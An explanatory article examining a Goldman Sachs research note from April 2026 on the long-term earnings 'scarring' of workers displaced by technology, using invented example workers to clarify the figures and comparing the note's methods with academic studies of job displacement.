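# Lasting pay cuts after technology takes a job: the Goldman Sachs study of April 2026

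## What the study asked and what it found

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer cut it, not because the worker quit or was dismissed for conduct. Some displaced workers find similar work within weeks, but others take a worse job and still earn less years later. Economists call such lasting harm scarring, whether it takes the form of lower pay, repeated unemployment or reduced savings. New technology is one of many reasons employers cut jobs. Word processors reduced the need for typists, digital cameras eliminated most photo lab jobs, and many people expect AI to do something similar to a wider range of office work.

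On Monday 6 April 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, two economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a research note on what happens to people in the years after technology takes their job. The bank had already estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers over a decade, or about 11 million people according to Wallace's CNN story on the note, *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*. That estimate doesn't measure how much each person would lose. The problem would be much bigger if 11 million people never got back to their old earnings path than if they each spent six weeks between similar jobs.

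Nobody had yet lived through the ten years after losing a job to AI, so Mei and Rindels studied earlier technologies. They identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, and used long-running government surveys of more than 20,000 people to follow those who lost jobs in these occupations.

The fullest public account of the results is Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (2026). People displaced from the disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than people displaced from more stable ones, and their loss of real earnings on returning to work was more than 3% larger. Over the ten years after the job loss, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced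 workers. The effects were worse for people who lost their jobs in a recession. People displaced early in their careers also built up less wealth, bought homes later and were less likely to be married. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest, and people who retrained did somewhat better.

### A typist laid off in 1994

Almost every number in that paragraph is a comparison, which is easy to misread without a concrete case. Carol, an invented worker, types letters and claim forms for an insurance company and loses her job in 1994, when the company gives its managers word processors and shuts the typing pool. A typist is a safe example because Goldman's analysts, in a separate report of October 2026, put typists on a list of 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, along with file clerks, telephone operators and photo processors. Employment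 in the 25 fell by an average of about 25% within five years, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

Carol is a technology-displaced worker because her employer cut her job and technology was shrinking her occupation. The term doesn't mean that she worked in the technology industry, and her employer sells insurance.

Suppose she earned $20,000 in the year before the layoff and earns $27,500 ten years later, a rise of 37.5% before inflation. If prices rose by 25% over the same decade, her $27,500 buys only what $22,000 bought in 1994. Her *real* earnings, meaning earnings adjusted for inflation, have grown by 10%. Without that adjustment, inflation could make a decade of nearly stagnant pay look like strong growth. All the earnings results in the April note are in real terms.

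Whether 10% is a bad outcome depends on how other people did, so Mei and Rindels used two comparison groups. Two more imaginary workers, Ruth and Denise, also earned $20,000 in 1994. Ruth cooks in a school canteen until the school district cuts her job to save money. Technology was not shrinking her occupation, so she represents the other displaced workers. Denise keeps her job throughout and represents the never-displaced workers. The growth rates below are invented, but the differences between them match those Mei and Rindels found.

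| Invented worker | Real earnings before | Real earnings ten years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol, technology-displaced | $20,000 | $22,000 | 10% |
| Ruth, displaced from a stable occupation | $20,000 | $23,000 | 15% |
| Denise, never displaced | $20,000 | $24,000 | 20% |

Carol's earnings growth is 10 percentage points below Denise's. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, here 20 minus 10. Wilkins confuses percentage points with percent in the Futurism article *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World*, writing that displaced workers' earnings grew "nearly 10 percent slower" than those of their peers. Taken literally, that would mean Carol's earnings grew 18% while Denise's grew 20%, leaving Carol only $400 a year behind. Under the study's actual finding, she is about $2,000 a year behind. The 10-point gap built up over the decade, widening by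 roughly one point a year.

Wallace makes a different, smaller mistake in the CNN story, which puts technology-displaced workers' real earnings 10 percentage points *below* those of other people after ten years. The 10-point gap is in earnings growth, not in pay. In the table, Carol's pay is $2,000, or 8.3%, below Denise's $24,000. The two figures are close enough here that the mistake matters little.

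As the table shows, a worker can suffer a "lasting pay cut" even if her pay rises. Carol earns more in real terms than she did before the layoff, but without it she would probably have done about as well as Denise. If Denise's pay had grown 5%, the same 10-point gap would have left Carol at $19,000, less than she started with. The published gap measures how far displaced workers' pay growth fell short of other workers', so we can't tell from it alone whether the typical technology-displaced worker ended up earning more or less than before.

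The two comparison groups help separate the harm of losing any job from the extra harm of losing one in a trade that technology is shrinking. The gap between Carol and Denise includes both harms. Ruth has suffered only the first, so the gap between Carol and Ruth is a better guide to what technology added. Simple subtraction suggests that about half of the 10-point shortfall comes with displacement of any kind and the other half with displacement from a disrupted occupation. This split is rough because typists and cooks differ in more ways than their exposure to word processors, and its accuracy depends on how well the researchers accounted for those differences.

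The shorter-run figures need the same care, because the extra month of searching and the 3% are both differences between displaced workers. If Ruth needed three months to find work, Carol needed about four. Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, a Business Insider story, opens with a summary line saying that technology-displaced workers take an average pay cut of 3% when they return to work. That line omits the comparison, but the body of the story includes it.

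### Routine and abstract tasks

Mei and Rindels' explanation for the losses depends on the distinction between routine and abstract tasks. Routine tasks follow set rules closely enough for earlier machines or software to do them. Abstract tasks need analysis, judgement or problem-solving. In 1994, Carol did a routine task when she copied a handwritten letter onto a clean page. Somebody else in the office did the abstract task of deciding what the company should tell an angry policyholder.

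Most jobs mix easy tasks with expert ones. In the Goldman Sachs podcast episode *How will AI impact the labor market*, Neil Thompson of MIT says that firms in the 1980s tried to automate routine tasks that one could imagine building into a computer's workflow, but ended up automating only a fraction of them. In his account, the effect on pay depended on which part of the job the machine took over. Spell-checkers took over the easy part of proofreading and left the hard part, such as judging how to structure an argument. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. Satellite navigation replaced the expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so many more people could drive for a living and wages fell.

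The April study follows displaced workers, the ones who had to leave their jobs. The proofreaders who gained were the ones who stayed, and the two groups can fare very differently in the same occupation at the same time. The taxi drivers would not count as displaced by technology, because Mei and Rindels chose occupations with falling employment and the number of drivers rose. The study does not cover cases where technology lowers people's pay without displacing them.

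For those who did have to leave, the note's main explanation is "occupational downgrading." In the passage Sor quotes, technology-displaced workers tend to move into more routine occupations that require fewer analytical and interpersonal skills, probably because the technology that eliminated their old jobs also made their knowledge less valuable. In 1993, Carol earned a decent wage because she typed quickly and accurately. Two years later, every manager had a word processor, few employers would pay extra for fast typing, and she took a job sorting mail. A count of the jobless would record her as recovered, but mail sorting is also on Goldman's October list, which makes a second layoff more likely. This fits another result Sor reports, that the risk of another spell of unemployment stayed higher for ten years after the first displacement.

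### From typists to AI

The headline number describes workers like Carol, whose occupations shrank from 1980 onwards because of computers, office software and other technologies. None of these estimates describes people who lost their jobs to the AI systems now in use. The ten-year result cannot include them, because anyone with a full ten-year record when the note came out had lost the job by April 2016, more than six years before the release of ChatGPT.

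The claim that "AI-displaced workers face lasting pay cuts" is therefore an inference from the record of earlier technologies, based on the assumption that displacement by AI will resemble it. Mei and Rindels worded it as an inference. In the passage that Sor quotes, they wrote that "similarly to previous waves of technological change", displacement by AI "could impose lasting costs on affected workers". Someone might accept every historical estimate in the note and still doubt that the same pattern will hold for AI. The damage might turn out smaller, or it might turn out larger, for instance if AI also takes over the abstract tasks that earlier displaced workers could move up into.

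Some accounts described the study as if it had measured the effects of AI. OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, treats the study as a finding about harm that AI has already caused. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. HR Grapevine's *'FOBO'* (2026), an article for personnel managers, describes the note as a warning to "tech workers being displaced by AI", which gets both the workers and the technology wrong. Evidence on people who lost AI-exposed jobs (jobs with many tasks that current AI could do or speed up) came only later, when Mei published a first look at layoffs since 2025. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) covered it that October.

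### A bank's note, known through the press

The April study is a research note, a short paper that a bank's economists write for its clients. Its readers are mostly investors, and it is not peer-reviewed. Goldman publishes some of this work on its public site. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), for example, appeared there on 24 April and estimates that AI has reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year. No public copy of the Mei and Rindels note seems to exist, so people outside Goldman's client list know it through journalists who quote it.

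News stories about the note are a weaker source than the note itself, but they are usable. The Fortune, CNN and Business Insider stories agree on the main figures, and all three quote whole sentences from the note. Their agreement is good evidence that the reporters copied the numbers correctly, but not that the numbers are right, since all three stories rely on the same document. Lichtenberg's April article in Fortune carries a notice that the magazine's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the result, which is a reason to rely more on its direct quotations than on its paraphrases.

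A more serious gap is that the three stories give no margins of error, so "nearly 10 percentage points" could be a precise estimate or the middle of a wide range. The 5-point difference between Carol and Ruth is probably less certain, because it is smaller and rests only on displaced workers, a fraction of the 20,000 people in the surveys. It is also the most direct measure of what technology adds to the effect of an ordinary layoff.

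## Who counts as displaced by technology

The 5-point difference between Carol and Ruth measures the added effect of technology only if people like Carol lost their jobs to technology. The survey interviewers never asked them whether they had. Mei and Rindels inferred it from the occupation, but an employer can cut a job in a shrinking occupation for reasons unrelated to technology.

### Two birth cohorts

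The study uses the National Longitudinal Surveys, government surveys in which interviewers return to the same people for decades. Lichtenberg describes two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. These match the two surveys on the web page *National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979* by NORC, the research organisation that conducts the interviews. Members of the older cohort were born between 1957 and 1964. NORC interviewed them every year from 1979 to 1994 and has interviewed them every two years since. The younger cohort has about 9,000 members, born between 1980 and 1984.

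The older cohort had 12,686 people when it began, according to Kletzer and Fairlie's *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers* (2003). Together the two cohorts had nearly 21,700 people, which is presumably the source of Goldman's "more than 20,000". If so, that figure includes everyone who entered the surveys, whether or not they were displaced.

The birth years also limit who the "40 years of data" covers. In 1985 the oldest person in either cohort was 28, so the study excludes a typist who lost her job that year at 50. It also excludes everyone born between 1965 and 1979. Carol could be in it only if she was in her thirties, or just under 30, when the typing pool closed in 1994. For workers past 50, the ten-year results include only job losses from about 2007 onwards, so the evidence is thin on the age group that many people worry about most.

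### Why the job ended

When someone has left an employer, the interviewer asks why and records the answer under a fixed code. *Attachment A*, a proposal for small changes to the younger cohort's questionnaire, reproduces the list of 18 codes. They include layoff, closure of the workplace, being fired, the end of a project, transport problems and many kinds of quitting. There is no code for technology, so a clerk replaced by software is recorded as a "layoff," the same as a clerk laid off because sales fell.

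Researchers then have to decide which codes count as displacement. Kletzer and Fairlie made several decisions to define it in their work on the older cohort. They left out people who were in school during the year and jobs averaging under 25 hours a week. They accepted only "layoff" and "plant closing" as reasons. They also removed anyone who had returned to the same employer by the following year's interview, since that layoff had been temporary. They discarded the years 1979 to 1983 because the questionnaire didn't separate temporary from permanent layoffs until 1984.

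Those are Kletzer and Fairlie's rules, and the press reports don't include Goldman's. The last rule matters because the April study starts in 1980. Unless Mei and Rindels also skipped the first few years, some of the workers they counted as displaced in that period returned to their old jobs within months. Those years included two recessions, when temporary layoffs are common.

Kletzer and Fairlie's figures also suggest roughly how many people the comparisons depend on. In an average year between 1984 and 1993, 6.7% of the working men in their sample and 3.9% of the working women lost a job, or roughly 2,900 job losses over the decade. If a tenth of those were in technology-disrupted occupations, Carol's group for that decade would have about 290 members. The real fraction could be higher or lower, but a group of many thousands would be surprising.

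### Which occupations technology was shrinking

To pick each decade's disrupted occupations, Mei and Rindels had to measure the decline in employment and also decide that technology caused it.

An occupation's decline can be measured by its number of workers or by its share of all jobs. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) traces the US job market back to 1880 using shares, which it prefers to head counts because the size of the labour force changes. By that measure, front-office jobs such as secretarial work and back-office jobs such as billing have together fallen by more than half since 1990. But an occupation's share can fall without anybody losing a job. An occupation with 1 million workers out of 100 million has a share of 1%. If it still has 1 million when the economy reaches 120 million jobs, its share has dropped by a sixth, even if nobody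 was laid off. The press reports mention only employment declines, which could mean either measure.

Attributing the decline to technology is harder. Deming and colleagues rely partly on productivity, the amount each worker produces. The US had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of about 25%, while productivity in retail sales grew faster than in other sectors. That is consistent with a shift to online shopping, since a drop in purchases alone would not obviously lead each remaining worker to sell more. Even so, Deming and colleagues call technology only the "likely" cause and their evidence that AI contributed "suggestive."

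The biggest gap in the public accounts is how Mei and Rindels decided which workers had been displaced by technology. The reports give no list of occupations, no cut-off for "steepest" and no method for separating technology from other causes. It is unclear how closely the list behind the April study overlaps with Goldman's October list of 25 disrupted occupations, which Zhao reproduced.

Choosing occupations separately for each decade was sensible because technology displaces workers from different occupations at different times. A travel agent laid off in 1985, before online booking, could be in the same group as Ruth, and one laid off in 2003 could be in Carol's.

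The comparison groups are also not clearly defined. According to the note, as quoted by Sor, the other displaced workers came from "more stable occupations." That could mean every occupation outside the disrupted list, or only the steady ones, with moderately shrinking occupations left out of both groups. The gap would probably be larger in the second case, because the study would be comparing the worst-hit occupations with the healthiest.

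It is unclear whether "never displaced", the label for Denise's group, covers a whole working life or just the ten years being measured. Somebody who goes 40 years without a layoff has had an unusually smooth career, and comparing Carol with such people makes her loss look bigger. The groups may also have differed before anyone lost a job, but that problem belongs with the ten-year results.

### Three other ways to count

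Much of the academic research on job loss uses employers' payroll records to identify displaced workers. Researchers find firms whose workforce shrank by 30% or more within about a year and count everyone who left as displaced. This method doesn't rely on workers to remember or explain their job loss, but it also counts some people who would have left anyway.

Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin tested this in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements* by matching payroll records to a Census Bureau survey that asked workers why they had left their jobs. Only 55% of those who left firms in a mass layoff gave a layoff, a bankruptcy or something similar as the reason. But the researchers also found that people quit shrinking firms more often than stable ones. Counting those extra departures, they estimated that the contraction caused about 85% of the exits. The 30% rule is fairly good at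 picking out people who lost their jobs because their employer was in trouble, but it misses most of them. Only 28% of the workers who told interviewers they had lost a job for this kind of reason had left a firm that shrank so sharply. Payroll records also don't show whether a firm shrank because of software, imports or bad management.

Every two years, interviewers for the Displaced Worker Survey ask adults whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years for certain reasons. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note*, workers count as displaced if their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The end of a seasonal job doesn't count, and the definition excludes the self-employed.

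For 2021 to 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 37.5% of displaced workers with at least three years in the job had lost it because the employer abolished the position or shift. Another 36.5% cited a closure or move, and 26% cited a lack of work. People replaced by software are probably counted mostly under abolished positions, but so are workers cut in ordinary reorganisations. A photo lab worker whose shop closed because customers had bought digital cameras would be counted under closures.

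The surveys rely on workers' memories, which is a weakness. People can easily forget a layoff that led quickly to a better job, or remember it as a career move. Members of the older National Longitudinal Surveys cohort have to think back two years at most, compared with three for the Displaced Worker Survey. Flaaen and colleagues cite California research that found that at most 14% of workers who left sharply shrinking firms reported a displacement in the Displaced Worker Survey. They attribute most of the difference from their own figure of 55% to poor recall. Mei used the Displaced Worker Survey for the October follow-up, which according to Lichtenberg covered more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Goldman's two studies therefore don't define displacement in quite the same way, which could partly explain any difference in their results.

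Researchers using these methods don't observe the technology arriving. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) come much closer in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, using Dutch records of how much each firm spent on automation. Firms tend to spend very little on automation for years and then a great deal at once, so the economists could date when a firm automated and follow the people who already worked there. The paper's July 2020 version covers 2000 to 2016 and every private sector except finance.

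Workers at automating firms became more likely to leave and lost income, mainly because they worked fewer days. The published paper, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, puts the five-year loss at 9% of one year's earnings. In an earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues found little change in wage rates. They also noted that automation acts more gradually than a mass layoff and displaces far fewer people.

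The 9% loss is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, including those who stayed and lost nothing. If ten of a firm's 100 workers left because of automation and bore the entire loss, each would lose 90% of a year's pay over the five years. The paper's abstract doesn't give the figure needed to do this calculation properly, so the 9% shouldn't be compared directly with Goldman's 10 points.

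Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. This seems to conflict with the April study, since computers eliminated the jobs in Carol's typing pool. The two findings may still be compatible, because most offices already had computers by 2000, and a firm that bought more was often just replacing old ones. Still, the result from Bessen and colleagues is a reason not to assume that every technology that shrinks an occupation hurts workers in the same way.

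Their method also misses some displaced workers whom Goldman's can catch. The photo lab in the earlier example automated nothing, but it went out of business because its customers bought the new technology. A researcher tracking firms' automation budgets would miss those job losses, whereas photo processing is an obvious candidate for any list of disrupted occupations.

### Four awkward cases

The table shows how each method would classify four invented people, assuming the April study's list included tellers, clerks, typists and travel agents, as the October list does.

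| Case | April study | Displaced Worker Survey | Mass-layoff research | Research on automating firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller whose branch closes in a merger | Technology-displaced | Displaced | Displaced if the bank shrank by 30% | Not in the data, which exclude finance |
| Clerk whose job moves abroad | Technology-displaced | Displaced | Displaced if the firm shrank by 30% | Included only if the firm also automated |
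| Typist who quits before the layoffs | Not displaced | Depends on her answer | Displaced if the firm shrank by 30% | Included only if the firm automated |
| Trainee travel agent whom nobody hires | Not displaced | Not displaced | Not displaced | Not included |

A bank teller might lose her job because two banks merged and needed only one of their two branches on the same street. The April study would count her as displaced by technology because her occupation was shrinking. That may be partly right, since the merged bank might have kept both branches open if half their customers hadn't started banking online. But the label allows for only one cause, so it leaves out the merger.

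Counting the clerk as displaced by technology is a clearer mistake. Scanned documents and cheap data links made it possible to move her work to another country, but a person there, rather than a machine, now does it for less money.

A typist saw word processors arrive in 1993 and took a receptionist's job before the layoffs. An interviewer would record "quit to take another job." Flaaen and colleagues have such cases in mind when they separate the reason a worker gives from the underlying cause. Under the April study's definition she isn't displaced, and if she never lost a job later, she could end up in Denise's group. If the new job paid badly, she would lower that group's earnings growth and make Carol's loss look smaller than it was. But the typists who left early may well have been the ones with the best prospects. In that case, those who stayed until the layoff would have struggled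 more than average anyway, and Carol's group would look worse for reasons that have little to do with the layoff.

The trainee finished her course in 2002, at 20, when agencies had stopped hiring. She lost no job, so none of the four methods would count her as displaced. Lichtenberg notes that the October data cover only "people who had a job to lose," and the April study also counts only such people as displaced. Cohorts in the National Longitudinal Surveys are defined by birth, not employment, so interviewers would have kept visiting her. Her bad start is in the data, but the study doesn't count it as harm caused by technology. An employer who shrinks an occupation by not replacing people who leave can do a lot of harm that no study of displaced workers will measure.

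### What wrong labels do to the 5-point gap

Suppose Carol's group has 100 people in it, and technology really cost 70 of them their jobs. The other 30 are people like the teller, and suppose that they went on to do as well as Ruth, whose real earnings grew by 15% over ten years. The group as a whole averaged 10%, which gives the published gap of 5 points. For the average to come out at 10% when 30 of the members managed 15%, the other 70 must have done worse:

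0.7 × growth of the 70 + 0.3 × 15% = 10%

Their growth is about 7.9%, which is 7.1 points below Ruth's. Dividing 5 by 0.7 gives the same gap more quickly. If only half the labels were right, the true gap would be 10 points.

Mistakes in Ruth's group also shrink the measured gap. Some people in "stable" occupations lose their jobs to machines too, as a canteen cook does when the employer puts in vending machines. If that happened to 10% of Ruth's group, the share of people displaced by technology would differ by only 60 percentage points between the two groups. The true gap would then be 5 divided by 0.6, or about 8.3 points. On this reasoning, random mislabelling makes Goldman's 5 points an underestimate.

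The reasoning breaks down if the mislabelled people did worse than Ruth, and there is good reason to think some did. Suppose a sewing-machine operator's factory closes in 1995 because imported shirts are cheaper. If better machines were also reducing jobs in her occupation, she could easily be counted in Carol's group. She would fare worse than a laid-off cook, because few factories anywhere want her skills. Her trouble is much the same as Carol's, though imports caused it. Weak demand can cause the same trouble when customers lose interest in a product and everyone who makes it is looking for work at once.

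If the 30 mislabelled people were all like her and fell 8 points behind Ruth, they would account for 2.4 of the 5 points (0.3 × 8). The other 2.6 points would come from the 70 people whom technology did displace, so their true gap would be only 3.7 points (2.6 ÷ 0.7). The published figure is too low if the mislabelled workers trailed Ruth by less than 5 points, and too high if they trailed her by more.

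Imports can distort the result even if every worker is classified correctly. A machine may have replaced a factory worker, but if imports were closing other factories in the same years, they caused part of her difficulty in finding new work. Avoiding this distortion would require looking separately at occupations little affected by trade.

Whether 5 points is too low or too high therefore depends on who is in Carol's group. It is more likely to be too low for typists and file clerks, who faced little competition from imports, but it could well be too high for factory workers. Deming and colleagues show that blue-collar work fell from about 40% of US jobs in 1960 to 20% by 2010, and note that manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast during most of that decline. But imports were also rising in those decades. A list of the April study's occupations, with the number of displaced workers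 in each, would help a lot in determining which error is larger.

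## A longer search and a lower-paid next job

Mei and Rindels wrote that people displaced from the occupations on the April study's list took "approximately one month longer to find a new job" and suffered "real earnings losses of more than 3% upon reemployment". For people displaced from more stable occupations, the losses were "negligible." Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

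Wallace reports the 3% as the loss itself, while Lichtenberg reports it as the amount by which the loss exceeded other displaced workers'. The note's wording supports Wallace, but the two figures are nearly the same because the other workers lost almost nothing. If Ruth, the canteen cook, earned $20,000 and goes back to work at $19,960, she has lost 0.2%. If Carol, the typist, goes from the same pay to $19,340, she has lost 3.3%, which is 3.1 points more than Ruth. So Business Insider's summary line had the right number when it called 3% the average pay cut.

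"3% larger" is definitely not a ratio here, which would mean that if Ruth lost $1,000, Carol lost $1,030. Technology would then make almost no difference.

The 3% pay cut covers only people who found work again, since someone still searching has no new wage to compare with the old one. The extra month of searching costs Carol about $1,670 in lost pay, nearly as much as a 3% cut would cost her over three years.

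### Carol looks for work

Mei and Rindels call occupational downgrading, the move into more routine work, "a key mechanism" behind these results. They observed the workers' new occupations, but only inferred that technology had eroded the value of their skills. The press reports don't give how many workers moved down, or how far.

An ordinary layoff doesn't reduce demand for the worker's skill. When the school district cuts Ruth's job, hospitals and restaurants still need cooks. But word processors reduce the need for typists at every office in the city within a few years, so the employers who would once have hired Carol are closing their own typing pools.

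Suppose 90 cooks are looking for work in Ruth's city and employers advertise 30 cooking jobs a month. Each cook has about a one-in-three chance of getting a job in any month, so the average wait is three months. Typists used to face the same odds, but by 1994 there are only 15 typing jobs a month for 90 typists. Carol's chance is now one in six, and if she looks only for typing jobs, she can expect to wait six months.

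She can't afford to. After three months she starts applying for any job, and in the fourth month she accepts one sorting mail for $19,400. The mail room doesn't pay extra for fast typing, which had been worth $600 a year to the insurance company.

In the first year after the layoffs, Ruth works nine months at her old rate and earns $15,000. Carol works eight months at the lower rate and earns about $12,930. Of the $2,070 difference, $400 comes from Carol's lower wage and the rest from her extra month without work. In the second year the gap is $600, but the ten-year results suggest that it grows later.

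Carol could have shortened her search by taking the mail room job in the first week, or avoided the pay cut by waiting longer for a typing job. When demand for their work falls, people can partly trade a longer search for better pay, so either number alone understates the harm.

Carol's 3% pay loss equals the average, but few displaced workers may have lost about that much. If 20 out of 100 took jobs paying 15% less and the other 80 matched their old pay, the average loss would also be 3%.

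### Evidence from job advertisements

The closest academic test of this mechanism is by Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*. They used a database of nearly all US online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation was changing. If 30% of an occupation's advertisements asked for computer or software skills in 2007 and 50% did in 2017, its score was 20 percentage points. They then took people from the Displaced Worker Survey who had lost a job and found another, and estimated an equation of this form:

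change in log real earnings = α + β × (rise in computer requirements in the old occupation) + controls + error

The controls include age, education, years in the lost job, time out of work and the change in the occupation's share of employment. The coefficient β measures how much more pay people lost when their old occupation was changing faster. Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) estimates β at −0.0345, from 6,742 workers. This means pay fell by about 3.4% more for each standard deviation of extra change, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 6%. If the scores follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above the average is changing faster than about five in six others.

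The 3.4% does not confirm Goldman's 3%, because Mei and Rindels compared the hardest-hit occupations with stable ones, whereas Braxton and Taska estimated a slope across all occupations. Their figure also depends on the unit they chose. Their estimate does support the claim that technological change in the old occupation increases the earnings workers lose after a layoff. Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

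Their explanation is close to Goldman's, except that in theirs the old occupation still has vacancies, but the new jobs require skills that the displaced worker lacks. Architects had the largest rise in computer requirements. An architect who had always drawn by hand might have found plenty of firms hiring in 2017, but nearly all of them would have wanted someone who could use design software. He would then have had to take lower-paid work that still used his existing skills.

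Workers' moves between occupations fit this account. About a third of the displaced workers in the sample moved to a lower-paying occupation, and Braxton and Taska found that each additional standard deviation of change in the old occupation raised the probability of such a move by 14.6 percentage points. Nearly 80% of those who switched out of the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of those who switched out of the slowest-changing occupations.

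But they found no sign of the extra month out of work that Goldman reported. Workers one standard deviation above the average in exposure were out of work only 0.21 weeks (about a day and a half) longer than those one standard deviation below it, and that difference could easily be chance. The fast-changing occupations weren't shrinking, either. Architects, for example, faced new technology as typists did, but their jobs weren't disappearing as typists' jobs were. People in fast-changing occupations were also no more likely to lose their jobs.

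The appendix also contains estimates for occupations that were losing employment share, which is closer to what Goldman studied. The table compares the two kinds of change, each estimated while holding the other constant. The estimates include people who had not found work by the time of the survey. The signs for employment share are reversed here to describe a decline.

| One standard deviation more of | Chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation* | Time out of work | Chance of having a job when surveyed |
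|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in computer requirements | 14.8 points higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Decline in employment share | No clear effect | 1.2 weeks longer (weak evidence) | 1.7 points lower |

*Among people who found new work.

On these estimates, shrinking occupations make it harder to find a job, and changing skill requirements push people into worse-paid ones. A typist in 1994 faced both problems, since there were fewer jobs for typists and the remaining office jobs increasingly required computer skills. That could explain why Mei and Rindels found a longer search and lower pay together in the Goldman study.

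The search effect still looks small next to Goldman's. At 1.2 weeks per standard deviation, a search would last an extra month only if the worker's occupation were shrinking about three and a half standard deviations faster than the comparison group's. A gap that wide is possible, because Mei and Rindels chose the occupations with the steepest declines. But the 1.2-week estimate falls by half, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, when Braxton and Taska group occupations differently.

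### The same test in Carol's time

Online advertisements from 2007 to 2017 are too recent to cover the typing pools, so Braxton and Taska also used newspaper advertisements that other researchers had collected from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted how often the words "computer," "software" and "spreadsheets" appeared for each occupation, then matched the change in frequency between 1982 and 2000 to 14,010 people who had lost jobs in those years and found new ones.

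The pay effect also appeared in the earlier period but was smaller, at about 1.3% per standard deviation. It was almost the same among people who worked full time both before and after the layoff, so it probably reflects lower wages rather than shorter hours. The two periods' estimates aren't strictly comparable because the advertisements and measures differ. Still, the link between changing skills and lower pay after a layoff existed well before the recent period, which matters for a study that starts in 1980.

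Workers in the 1982–2000 sample averaged $835 a week in the job they lost and $746 in the new one, in 2012 dollars, a drop of nearly 11%. This also makes Goldman's word "negligible" surprising. Most displaced workers in any period come from occupations that are not among the worst-hit, so it is hard to see how people like Ruth could have lost almost nothing.

Age may be part of the answer. Braxton and Taska's sample includes people up to 65, while nobody in Goldman's surveys was over 43 in 2000. Younger workers' pay tends to rise quickly, so comparing their pay before and after a layoff can hide what the layoff cost them. An average near zero can also hide many pay cuts. Lichtenberg cites government figures showing that, of the long-tenured workers who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, only about 49% earned at least as much as before. In the previous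 survey the figure was 62%, which still left more than a third with a pay cut.

For these reasons, the gap between Goldman's two groups is probably more reliable than the loss estimated for either group. If the method understated everyone's losses by the same amount, the gap would not change.

### Who takes the pay cut

If downgrading is the main mechanism, earnings losses after displacement should fall mostly on workers who move to lower-paying occupations. The economist Christopher Huckfeldt found this in research published in 2022, according to Braxton and Taska. Their question-and-answer summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, reports a similar pattern in their own data, where people leaving the most exposed occupations account for the result.

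Ljubica Nedelkoska and colleagues estimate that fifteen years after losing their jobs, workers who had changed occupation still earned 16.5% less than if they had stayed in the old one, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute. The researchers grouped these workers by how many new skills the next job required and how many old ones it made useless. Carol would be a "downskiller," because sorting mail requires few new skills and doesn't use her typing.

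These patterns don't prove that changing occupation causes the loss. Suppose three typists apply for the last typing job in the city. The fastest gets it and keeps her pay, while the other two go to the mail room. Some of the later pay gap would come from differences between the typists, and would have appeared in some form even if all three had stayed in the trade. Braxton and Taska's main estimate is less open to this objection because it depends on what happened to the occupation, not on what each worker did next.

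People also commonly move down the occupational ladder without being laid off. Forsythe (2018) estimates that about 7% of employed people do so each year and that their real wages fall by about 1%. The average loss in the Goldman study is three times as large, even though it must include some people who didn't move down. Either displaced workers move further down the ladder than others who move down, or something besides the change of occupation is lowering their pay.

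### Other reasons that pay falls

Economists have proposed several explanations. Carrington and Fallick (2014), in *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, reviewed them and concluded that skills and the match between worker and job were important, but couldn't rule out the others. The right remedy depends on the cause. A spreadsheet course would help Carol if she lacks skills, but much less if employers distrust anyone who has been out of work for four months.

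*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) found that losing an employer that paid more than others for the same work explained only 17% of the losses among workers displaced in Washington State during the recession that began in late 2007. A typist who leaves such an employer will probably earn less in her next job. But 70% of the displaced workers moved to employers that were at least as generous, and they still took substantial cuts in hourly pay.

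A declining industry could make this effect larger. As *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* points out, workers facing a shrinking number of factory jobs may have to search for longer, change occupation and enter lower-paying service work. For them, losing a high-paying employer is one way the industry's decline lowers their pay, so the two explanations aren't really rivals.

The lost match between worker and employer is a more likely explanation. A worker can be worth more to one employer than to any other, as Carol was if she had learned to read every claims manager's handwriting. Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the wage losses to the end of such matches. That share, Braxton and Taska's 45% for technology and the 17% for employers add up to more than 100%, but the categories can overlap. A typist who moves to a mail room leaves a job that suited her for one that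 doesn't, so some of what looks like a lost match may be occupational downgrading.

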